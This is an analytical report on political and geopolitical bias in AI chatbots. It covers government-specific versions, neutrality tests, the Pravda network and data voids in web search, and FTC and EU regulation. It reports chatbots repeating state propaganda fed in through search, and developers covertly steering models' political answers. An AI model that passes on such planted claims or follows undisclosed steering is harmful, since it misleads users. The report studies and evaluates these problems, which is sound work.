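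One unnamed source said the UAE hoped for this, but OpenAI is not known to have agreed to it, and the parties were still working out the details. OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor that the version was for the government's use. People in the UAE will still have the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

OpenAI's promises about facts and omissions apply to products that it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, so they may not cover a version built with G42 for civil servants. OpenAI's general rules for its models apply to every deployment and include a ban on using the models for manipulation, persecution or mass surveillance. But it is unclear whether a government's preferred account of a border dispute would count as manipulation.

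Iran has controlled Abu Musa and the two Tunb islands since 1971, but the UAE claims them. Under the consumer promise, ChatGPT would have to present Iran's case to users in Abu Dhabi as it does elsewhere. A government version that called the islands occupied Emirati territory and left out Iran's case would fail that standard, but it might not break any promise OpenAI has made for such a product. An official could paste the text into a briefing or a textbook, and its readers would see no notice.

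According to Albergotti, OpenAI makes local versions through post-training rather than building new models. A political line introduced this way would be in the model's parameters, where nobody can read it as they could a system prompt. To detect it, outsiders would have to test the local and global versions side by side, and they may not have access to a version reserved for a government.

### Maps that change with the viewer

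Technology companies have long shown users in different countries different maps of the same disputed territory. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Google Maps drew a solid border between the peninsula and the rest of Ukraine for users in Russia. Users in Ukraine saw no international border there, and most others saw a dashed line. Google shows all of Kashmir inside India to users in India, while users elsewhere see dashed lines around the disputed areas. Indian law makes it a crime to publish a map that conflicts with the official one. In 2019, Apple gave in to Russian demands and showed Crimea as Russian territory in its map and weather apps for users in Russia.

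A company can also show different place names in different countries. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered the US government to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. The following month, Google Maps adopted the new name for users in the United States and kept the old one for users in Mexico. Everyone else saw the old name with the new one in brackets. Mexico sued Google, arguing that Trump's order could apply only to the American part of the seabed.

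The case for treating chatbots the same way is that a company has to obey the law where it operates, and a local version is better than none. Someone in Delhi who needs directions gains little if Google leaves India over how it draws a border in the Himalayas. Similarly, a student in Abu Dhabi who wants help with chemistry gains little if a chatbot is withdrawn over its answers to political questions.

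Yet the main excuse for local maps, that a mapmaker has to draw some line and has little room to explain it, doesn't apply to prose. A chatbot can write in one sentence that Russia controls Crimea, that Ukraine claims it, and that the General Assembly sided with Ukraine. Mapmakers use dashed lines and double names to convey the same kind of information, and that approach suits chatbots much better than telling each country what its government wants to hear.

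Local maps are also easier to check than local versions of a chatbot. The number of disputed borders is limited, and anyone can compare two countries' maps and list the differences. If a company instead trains a model to treat Crimea as Russian, the effect may spread to answers about Russia's population, the legality of sanctions or who started the war, and no list would cover every affected answer. A chatbot will also generate arguments for its version if the user asks, which a map can't do.

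Finally, a map service usually has its user's location, but a model accessed through an API in someone else's product often has only the language of the question as a clue. A rule meant for Russia could therefore apply to Russian speakers in Kyiv or Berlin.

### Pressure from governments, and reasons to give in

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Its answers were much more guarded when it was asked the same about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's junior minister for information technology, said the answer about Modi broke Indian law. Google said that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

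On 1 March, weeks before a general election, the ministry issued an advisory that covered far more than Gemini. It told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to make sure their models did not threaten the integrity of elections. After protests from start-ups and investors, Chandrasekhar said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. A new version on 15 March dropped the need for permission but still asked companies to label unreliable models.

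Gemini's critics had a point, since a model that discusses such an accusation against one leader but avoids it for two others applies a double standard. But a company can remove the double standard by having the model answer all three questions or none. A threatened company will tend to choose refusal, because it is less likely to draw complaints from ministers.

Governments can also ban a product directly. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdogan and other figures, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Grok's posts about Erdogan were vulgar abuse, so the case is weak evidence of how Turkey would treat sober criticism, but it shows how quickly a company can lose a market. China goes further, requiring political restrictions before a chatbot reaches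 the public.

American companies also face pressure at home. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test for political bias while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". The federal government also has rules against ideological steering in the AI systems it buys.

Companies also have a financial reason to comply. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025 in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. Albergotti writes that Abu Dhabi could be crucial again as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seeks another $50 billion. G42 is also a partner in Stargate, the data centre project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, and is building a huge campus for it in the Emirates. OpenAI would therefore risk losing money if it refused a request from Abu Dhabi, though none of this proves that it has traded political content for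 investment.

Companies also have commercial reasons to resist government censorship. Censorship brings bad press, and Albergotti points out that users under strict rules may switch to open-weight models that run on their own computers. He expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media. That may be true for determined users, but most people use the app already on their phone or the one their employer provides.

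### What the companies' neutrality rules and tests cover

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should be accurate, and should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It should also represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Anthropic rewards this behaviour in post-training and repeats the rules in the system prompt of its Claude app.

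OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) names five kinds of failure: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without a valid reason.

Both companies thus aim for balance on contested questions and accuracy on factual ones. Neither list includes a way to tell whether a border dispute is contested or factual. If the companies rely on consensus to decide, they need to specify whose consensus counts.

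The companies test themselves in different ways:

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 500 questions on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics |
| Method | Five questions per topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | The same task for two opposing positions |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models | Claude Opus 4.1 was 95% even-handed, Sonnet 4.5 94% |
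| Where topics come from | US party platforms and cultural issues | Mainly US political debate |

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of answers showed signs of political bias. That percentage is of all answers in the sample, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 concerned a dispute between states, up to 10% of the answers about such disputes could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%.

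Anthropic's comparison of Claude with its competitors is uneven. It tested Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, although it had found that such prompts can make "a substantial difference". The missing prompt may have lowered GPT-5's score of 89%, but Gemini scored highest, at 97%, without one. Using Claude to grade Claude is less of a worry, since GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted neutral replies that did not do what the user asked.

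Grok 4's score of 96% is compatible with its behaviour in July, because Anthropic mainly checked whether a model helps both sides equally well. A model can write equally good essays for and against Israel and still look up its owner's opinion when someone asks which side it supports. xAI had also revised Grok's prompt between July and the test.

Neither test provides much evidence about bias on international disputes. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not assess international political contexts. OpenAI started with American English and reports that early results from other regions show the same main kinds of bias, but it gives no figures. Even if the kinds of bias are the same, such as covering one side more fully, they may appear far more often in answers about Taiwan than in answers about taxes. OpenAI also excluded web search, which many answers about current conflicts depend on.

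Both tests compare left with right, so adding a few foreign policy questions would not be enough to detect a bias towards one country. Republicans and Democrats agree on much of American policy towards China, so a model that favoured the United States in every dispute with China could still treat both parties equally and get a perfect score. To detect that bias, a tester has to compare how the model treats different countries, as Abboud and colleagues did by swapping the aggressor and the target.

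The Oversight Board's results show that a domestic test can miss a high refusal rate on requests about other countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests in Anthropic's test, but 59% of the Board's requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Board counted toothless flyers as refusals and tested the model outside the Claude app, without the app's system prompt.

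Anthropic has kept using the same test. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported scores of 95% and 96% for two newer models and announced a wider review of free expression with three outside organisations. In June 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 150 topics, again with its public system prompt. The company encouraged others that build on Claude to adopt that prompt's wording on even-handedness or something comparable.

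Customers who use Claude through the API may configure it to reflect their own values and perspectives, as long as they respect Anthropic's usage policy. A newspaper or a ministry can therefore offer a version of Claude that reflects its own view of Kashmir, and the 95% that Anthropic reports for the model would not measure that version's answers.

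## How web search brings state media into chatbot answers

OpenAI left web search out of its test for political bias, but a model that searches the web can repeat claims that were not in its training data. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports that testers asked the French model Mistral Large whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Mistral replied that it had, "as of August 2026". According to GDI, Russia had not taken Volnoye, and the claim came from sites aligned with the Russian state.

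### From the question to the citation

The software first turns the user's question into one or more searches. A false premise in the question can carry over into the search and bring up pages that repeat it. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so a search for why Ukraine bombed the monastery will match their version best. The chatbot can still correct the premise in a later step. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that all six chatbots tested corrected this one.

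A search engine then ranks the pages it finds, partly by how closely they match the search and partly by signs that they are reputable, such as links from other sites. Propagandists can influence both, as advertisers do.

The software selects a few pages from the top of the list and gives their text to the model. It can't use articles it can't open, so paywalls give free state media an advantage, as they do in training. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, points out that leading newspapers may also block AI crawlers. Blocking has already changed the web archives used for training. Li and colleagues counted English-language pages from government-funded or government-run outlets, including independent ones such as the BBC. The share from outlets under government editorial control rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to 93% a year later, mainly because the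 number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. Live search uses different crawlers, so the effect there may be smaller.

The model then writes an answer based on the selected pages and what it learned in training. It can state a claim as fact, attribute it to someone or reject it. The product then adds citations, but these are an incomplete record of what the model used. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. NPR cites a study that found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources.

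State outlets have the most influence when few other pages cover the question, which researchers call a data void. GDI built its questions around such voids. Each of the two models it tested gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and about 70% of them repeated the claim. Among the answers that repeated it, Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% and Claude in 28%. When asked about a Russian takeover of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from finding no evidence of a takeover to stating it as fact.

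Li and colleagues measured the effect of sources more directly by supplying state media along with the BorderLines questions. In one version, they paired a question in Russian with articles only from Russian outlets, a question in Ukrainian with articles only from Ukrainian outlets, and so on. When those articles were in English, written for foreign readers, two models' bias scores rose above 100%. Articles in the countries' own languages had less effect. The English articles may be more partisan, or the models may be more easily swayed in English.

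### The Pravda network

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that a group of websites called the Pravda network was probably meant to influence AI models more than human readers. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers on about 150 domains, in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, traced them to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month.

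Republishing an article on other sites can get it past defences that would stop a single outlet. A search engine that ranks the Russian state broadcaster RT low may still rank a copy of its article high, and the same claim on five sites can look like five confirmations. Copies can also seem more credible when other websites cite them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages cited the network, and that chatbots used its articles without disclosing the link to Russia. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the articles have also reached Common Crawl, a source of training data.

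The most widely cited test is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt written as if by a user trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. When asked why President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots accepted that he had, though the app had never been available in Ukraine.

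Only 56 of the answers linked to a Pravda article, and some of those refuted the claim. Chatbots often failed on these 15 claims and sometimes relied on Pravda pages, but these results don't support NewsGuard's statement that millions of Pravda articles are "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems.

Researchers got a very different result in April 2025, when they asked four chatbots the same 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) reports that only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, including some of those 21, cited Pravda, and almost all of them came from Microsoft's Copilot. The citations appeared when the question was about an obscure detail, and never for the three claims that major media had widely debunked. The paper concludes that data voids explain the citations better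 than deliberate manipulation, or "grooming", of the models.

Both explanations could be true, however. A network that publishes on subjects nobody else covers can deliberately exploit data voids, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could create a void artificially. The 416 answers they studied also came from only 13 questions, so the 5% figure could change considerably if the questions covered different claims.

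### What the questions asked for

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, counted citations instead of false statements. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes how it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. This gave 300 answers, 100 for each type of question:

| Type | Question on peace talks | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources |
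|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What are the main obstacles to peace? | 11% |
| Biased | Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war? | 18% |
| Malicious | A self-described journalist wants details of how Ukraine and NATO prolong the war for profit | 24% |

The overall figure was 18%, which ISD summarized as "almost one-fifth." ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources, and nearly three times as many for malicious questions as for neutral ones. Gemini cited the fewest and sometimes declined to answer loaded questions.

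Citing a state source can be appropriate. ISD's category includes official channels such as the Russian foreign ministry, an obvious source for Moscow's position on peace talks. The 18% therefore shows how often users could come across such sources, but not how often chatbots treated their claims as true. Only two links went to the Pravda network, so blocking it would have changed very little. ChatGPT also cited a copy of an RT article on an Azerbaijani website, which a block on RT's own site would have missed.

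The language of the question made little difference in ISD's test, but it mattered more in a NewsGuard test of Chinese claims. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English, not counting malicious questions. When asked in English, Mistral's chatbot correctly rejected a story about millions of Taiwanese signing a petition to impeach their president, but in Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua. Chatbots also did worse on claims about Taiwan (35%) than on claims about the West (20%), probably because few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news. The test used only ten claims, though, and three of the chatbots did worse in English.

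### A test with 6,000 questions

In December 2026 Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro published a much larger test in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They explain in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) that their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine. Five models gave nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model.

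The preprint *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026) measures whether an answer repeats Kremlin arguments, whether it gives the Kremlin's perspective without correcting it, and whether it cites known propaganda outlets. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions drawn from propaganda aligned with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

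Which model did best depended on the measure. ChatGPT rarely aligned with Kremlin positions, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains. A deployer that chose a model only by its citations could therefore pick one that is worse at correcting claims.

This is the best evidence so far on how common the problem is, because a handful of unusual questions can't determine the result. But an average over thousands of questions can hide the frequent repetition that GDI found on thinly covered subjects. Low alignment with the Kremlin also doesn't establish neutrality, since a model that repeated every statement by the Ukrainian government would do very well on this test.

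### Why the figures differ

| Test | Date | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | 45 on false claims, a third of them malicious | Repeats the claim | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | April 2025 | 13 on false claims | Supports the claim | 5% |
| ISD | October 2025 | 15 on the war, in five languages | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
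| NPR | July 2026 | 30 on false claims, half of them leading | Fails to debunk the claim fully | About 25% |
| GDI | October 2026 | On subjects with little mainstream coverage | Repeats the claim, with or without a caveat | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | December 2026 | 6,000 from propaganda and news | Aligns with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The tests behind the first two results used different questions, chatbots and scoring. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution, while the April researchers checked whether the chatbot had confirmed it. The tests took place within weeks of each other, so better models can't explain the gap between the results.

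The mix of questions in a test can also have a large effect on the result. If a chatbot repeats false claims in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 25% of answers to leading ones and 70% of answers to malicious ones, a test with equal numbers of each would give an overall rate of 33%. But a user who asked only neutral questions would get false claims in 5% of answers.

The think tank Demos asked five models about 50 claims from a fake human rights group set up by the founder of the Wagner mercenary force. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the group was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. The failure rate is about 17%, or about 47% if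 missing context counts as a failure. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model through the API, not ChatGPT.

In a test run with NewsGuard, NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search. Chatbots let false claims go unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, and they cited state-linked sites at about the same rate. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Search results were scored somewhat differently, because a results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot probably doesn't increase a person's exposure to foreign propaganda, at least in English.

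None of these tests measures how often real users receive propaganda, because the testers chose or generated all the questions. NewsGuard's figure helps in judging how chatbots respond to known falsehoods and hostile users, and GDI's how they respond to obscure claims. Greene and Shapiro's test comes closest to ordinary use.

### Excluding, demoting or labelling sources

A deployer can exclude state outlets from its searches. ISD recommends blocking Russian state-attributed sources or at least labelling them, and EU sanctions may limit a deployer's choice in Europe. But blocking sites doesn't necessarily keep their claims out of answers. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers for which the searches returned those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34), though the test was too small to rule out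 an effect. Mistral says its chatbot blacklists untrustworthy domains, but the chatbot cited Xinhua for the false story about the petition.

NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that adding the company's own data to commercial models worked much better and "completely eliminated" false claims in its test. NewsGuard sells such data. A filter will also do better on claims it already lists than on new ones.

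Exclusion can also introduce a slant. The database that Li and colleagues used lists Al Jazeera and RT as state-controlled, and since 2025 it has listed Voice of America that way too. A deployer that blocks only Russian outlets favours the US government's broadcaster over Russia's. If it blocks every outlet in the category, users lose Al Jazeera's reporting from the Middle East. And if the chatbot can't open official Russian sites, it has to rely on secondhand accounts of Russia's position on Crimea.

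FDD proposes ranking state-controlled media lower instead. This keeps those sources available but does little in a data void, where a demoted page may still come first. It also raises the same question of which governments' outlets to demote.

When Li and colleagues gave models articles from every country claiming a territory, the answers were more consistent across languages and less biased than when they paired each language with one country's media. But the answers were also less accurate, as measured by agreement with Wikipedia about who controlled the territory.

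Labels let users see where a claim comes from without hiding the claim. To be fair, a deployer has to label Voice of America as readily as TASS, and distinguish a broadcaster that a government funds from one whose reporting it controls. A label beside a link is also easy to miss, and it doesn't help if the model attributes the claim to the wrong source. In NPR's testing, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the story came from a fake video that imitated the magazine. The statement that Meta AI had found no official confirmation didn't appear until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

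Claude's answer about Volnoye is a better example because it attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and described it as not independently confirmed. A deployer could require the same for any government's unconfirmed claim about a war, including claims from Kyiv and Washington. Answers would be longer, and the model would still have to detect that five websites were repeating one ministry's statement.

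## What existing law demands of companies

Neither American nor European law requires a chatbot to treat governments even-handedly. A deployer that labels state media, or attributes a ministry's claim to the ministry, mostly does so by choice. Some rules affect political bias indirectly, but most are recent, and regulators have rarely applied them to content about disputes between states.

### What the US government demands as a customer

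President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

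Trump's executive order on "woke" AI applies to federal purchases. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that federal authorities should be wary of regulating how models work when private customers buy them.

The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles in a memorandum of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, which also lists exemptions, such as models under free, open-source licences. The memo directs sellers to measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.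 It lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves. This is a serious weakness in detecting geopolitical slant, because a seller could submit an excellent score on a left–right test like OpenAI's or Anthropic's without ever having checked how its model treats India and Pakistan. The buyer, the US government, is also a party to many disputes between states, so its agencies may not notice or mind a model that always favours the US position.

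### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that would apply this ban to companies that distort their models' outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives" (FTC, 2026). The commissioners voted 2–0 to ask for public comments.

The FTC does not appear to have finalised its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). At the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed, the official record still listed it as proposed and gave no effective date. Even a final version would create no new duties, though it would show companies which lawsuits to expect under a law that already binds them. The law firm BCLP writes in *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) that a policy statement is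 normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give.

The Commission starts its argument with marketing, saying that AI companies have represented, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the Commission cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

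The Commission infers from this that consumers expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. Its main evidence is that users accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time, a number that comes from a Forbes column about research by Anthropic. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) points out that the research found that 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. The others may have been busy or may have checked somewhere else, so the finding is weak evidence of whether users believe the model is neutral.

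The next premise is that deliberate steering defeats the expectation. The theory covers a model that gives a different answer because its developer trained it to serve an undisclosed aim, but not one that gets a date wrong because of its technical limits. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the developer's motive makes no difference. The Commission's example is a developer that corrects what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Inside Privacy (2026) adds changes made under political or public pressure, which could include a company softening its model's answers about a prime minister after a minister complains.

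Finally, the omission has to be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The Commission can usually presume this when a company makes an express claim, or when health or safety is at stake. For other omissions it needs evidence of what consumers expect, and the proposal is weakest on this point. A survey could show whether people would switch chatbots if they learned that theirs followed a government's position on a border, but the Commission cites no such evidence.

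A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The notice has to be more prominent and persistent the further an answer departs from what users expect.

The proposal also serves a domestic purpose, since Trump ordered the Commission in December 2025 to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The Commission says Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination could push companies into secretly steering their models' answers. Moriarty (2026), who advised a former FTC chair, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the case for overriding state law is weak because a company can obey both federal and state law by disclosing what it does.

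### Objections, and how good the replies are

In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) imagine an agency doing the same to newspapers. It would announce that papers promise the truth, that readers rely on this, and that any paper with an undisclosed agenda must change its editing or print a disclaimer, which few people would call consumer protection. The groups argue that training a model involves editorial choices at every stage, so there is no unaltered version to go back to, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

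Moriarty gives the best reply, although he is a critic of the proposal. On his reading, the theory covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models write, so a company may build a chatbot with any politics it likes, provided it doesn't claim otherwise. Grok's remarks about South Africa show how a case could work. If xAI had advertised that nobody scripts Grok's political answers, the Commission could have used the prompt of 14 May 2025 to prove the claim false without ruling on South African politics. The reply fails when a company claims only that its model is "accurate", because the Commission could not disprove that without deciding which answers are true.

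Szóka and colleagues at the think tank TechFreedom argue that the slogans in the proposal are puffery, meaning boasts too vague to be proved false. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news itself. The *Encyclopedia Americana* once promised "scholarly impartiality", but the FTC policed encyclopedia publishers for their sales practices, not their entries.

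This is right about slogans, but one of the cases that Szóka and colleagues describe shows its limit. The FTC sued Agora Financial over a book on diabetes. The court refused to assess the book's medical theories but found two misrepresentations in the advertising. One was the claim that the method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of the book was about diet. A seller of speech can therefore be liable for a specific falsehood about what the product contains, such as a false claim that "our answers on disputed borders are the same in every country".

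The former FTC official Sayyed (2026) objects that the Commission must find evidence of an implied claim in each case and cannot assume one for a whole industry. The joint commenters add that xAI and Anthropic make different promises, so consumers have reason to expect different products. An old precedent also counts against the Commission. In *International Harvester*, a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the Commission's staff argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The Commission rejected this argument because it would expand deception by omission "virtually without limits".

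The Commission could reply that AI companies have not been silent, because they advertise accuracy. It could also run the surveys, but until it does, this objection succeeds against the proposal as written.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. Courts generally allow the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about products. A notice that a chatbot puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. Both comments object that it would make a company condemn its own product.

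A narrower duty to publish only system prompts answers most of these objections. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that such a duty might survive in court, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't commit the company to an opinion. The executive order already lets sellers show their ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts. The joint comment also cites a survey by Anna Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. However, a system prompt would not reveal a slant that came from post-training.

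The free-market R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees with the FTC that differing state laws are a problem and argues that Congress should deal with them. But it calls any FTC attempt to find ideological distortion in outputs "algorithmic speech policing". One could reply that the FTC plainly has authority over some hidden influences on answers. TechFreedom concedes that a chatbot may deceive users if it recommends a product because of a hidden financial interest. If a government paid for a favourable account of a border, the user would be just as unaware of the payment, but the answer would be political speech and a court might well protect it.

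TechFreedom also trusts the market, since users can ask several chatbots the same question. That reveals differences between companies, but it doesn't help a user in Delhi who can't see what the same chatbot tells people in Lahore.

The proposal is mostly about domestic politics, and Calvert notes that all but one of its examples are hypothetical. The think tank FDD wants to extend the theory to foreign influence. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) asks the Commission to treat heavy, undisclosed reliance on "adversarial" state sources as a material omission. FDD compares this reliance to a paid endorsement, for which the FTC already requires disclosure. The comparison is loose, because RT doesn't pay a chatbot company to cite it. A rule limited to adversaries would also leave out Voice of America and the media of friendly governments,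 which would make consumer protection depend on one country's foreign policy.

### What EU law requires of chatbots

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, does not require political neutrality. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so it is unlikely to cover a single slanted paragraph about a border.

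Article 53 places further duties on developers of general-purpose models, including publishing a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary includes a list of the web domains from which the developer scraped the most text. The list would show whether a developer had collected a lot from the *People's Daily* website, but it would not identify most of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found, because that text was on sites with no recognisable link to the state.

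The Act sets a stricter standard for the most capable models. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Systemic risks are large-scale risks that stem from those capabilities, including harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists harmful manipulation, including the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations, as one such risk. This would cover a government's use of a model for mass persuasion, but probably not a mild preference that a model had absorbed from Chinese text.

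The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation 2022/2065, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks they pose to freedom of information, media pluralism, civic discourse and elections. They must also reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

These duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In April 2023 it designated Google Search and Bing, along with platforms such as X, Facebook and YouTube. Google's AI summaries and Grok's public replies on X are therefore part of designated services. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google, Microsoft and several platforms how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including false answers that could mislead voters.

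A standalone chatbot is hard to classify under the DSA, because the law regulates services that carry or search other people's content, and a chatbot generates its own. But a chatbot that searches the web is partly a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. In early 2026 the European Commission was still examining whether to designate it. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, however many users the company already has.

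### Sanctioned outlets as sources

Since March 2022, EU sanctions (Article 2f of Regulation 833/2014) have prohibited operators from broadcasting content from listed Russian outlets, or helping to broadcast it, "by any means". The list began with RT and Sputnik, and the Council of the EU has since added others, including RIA Novosti and Izvestia.

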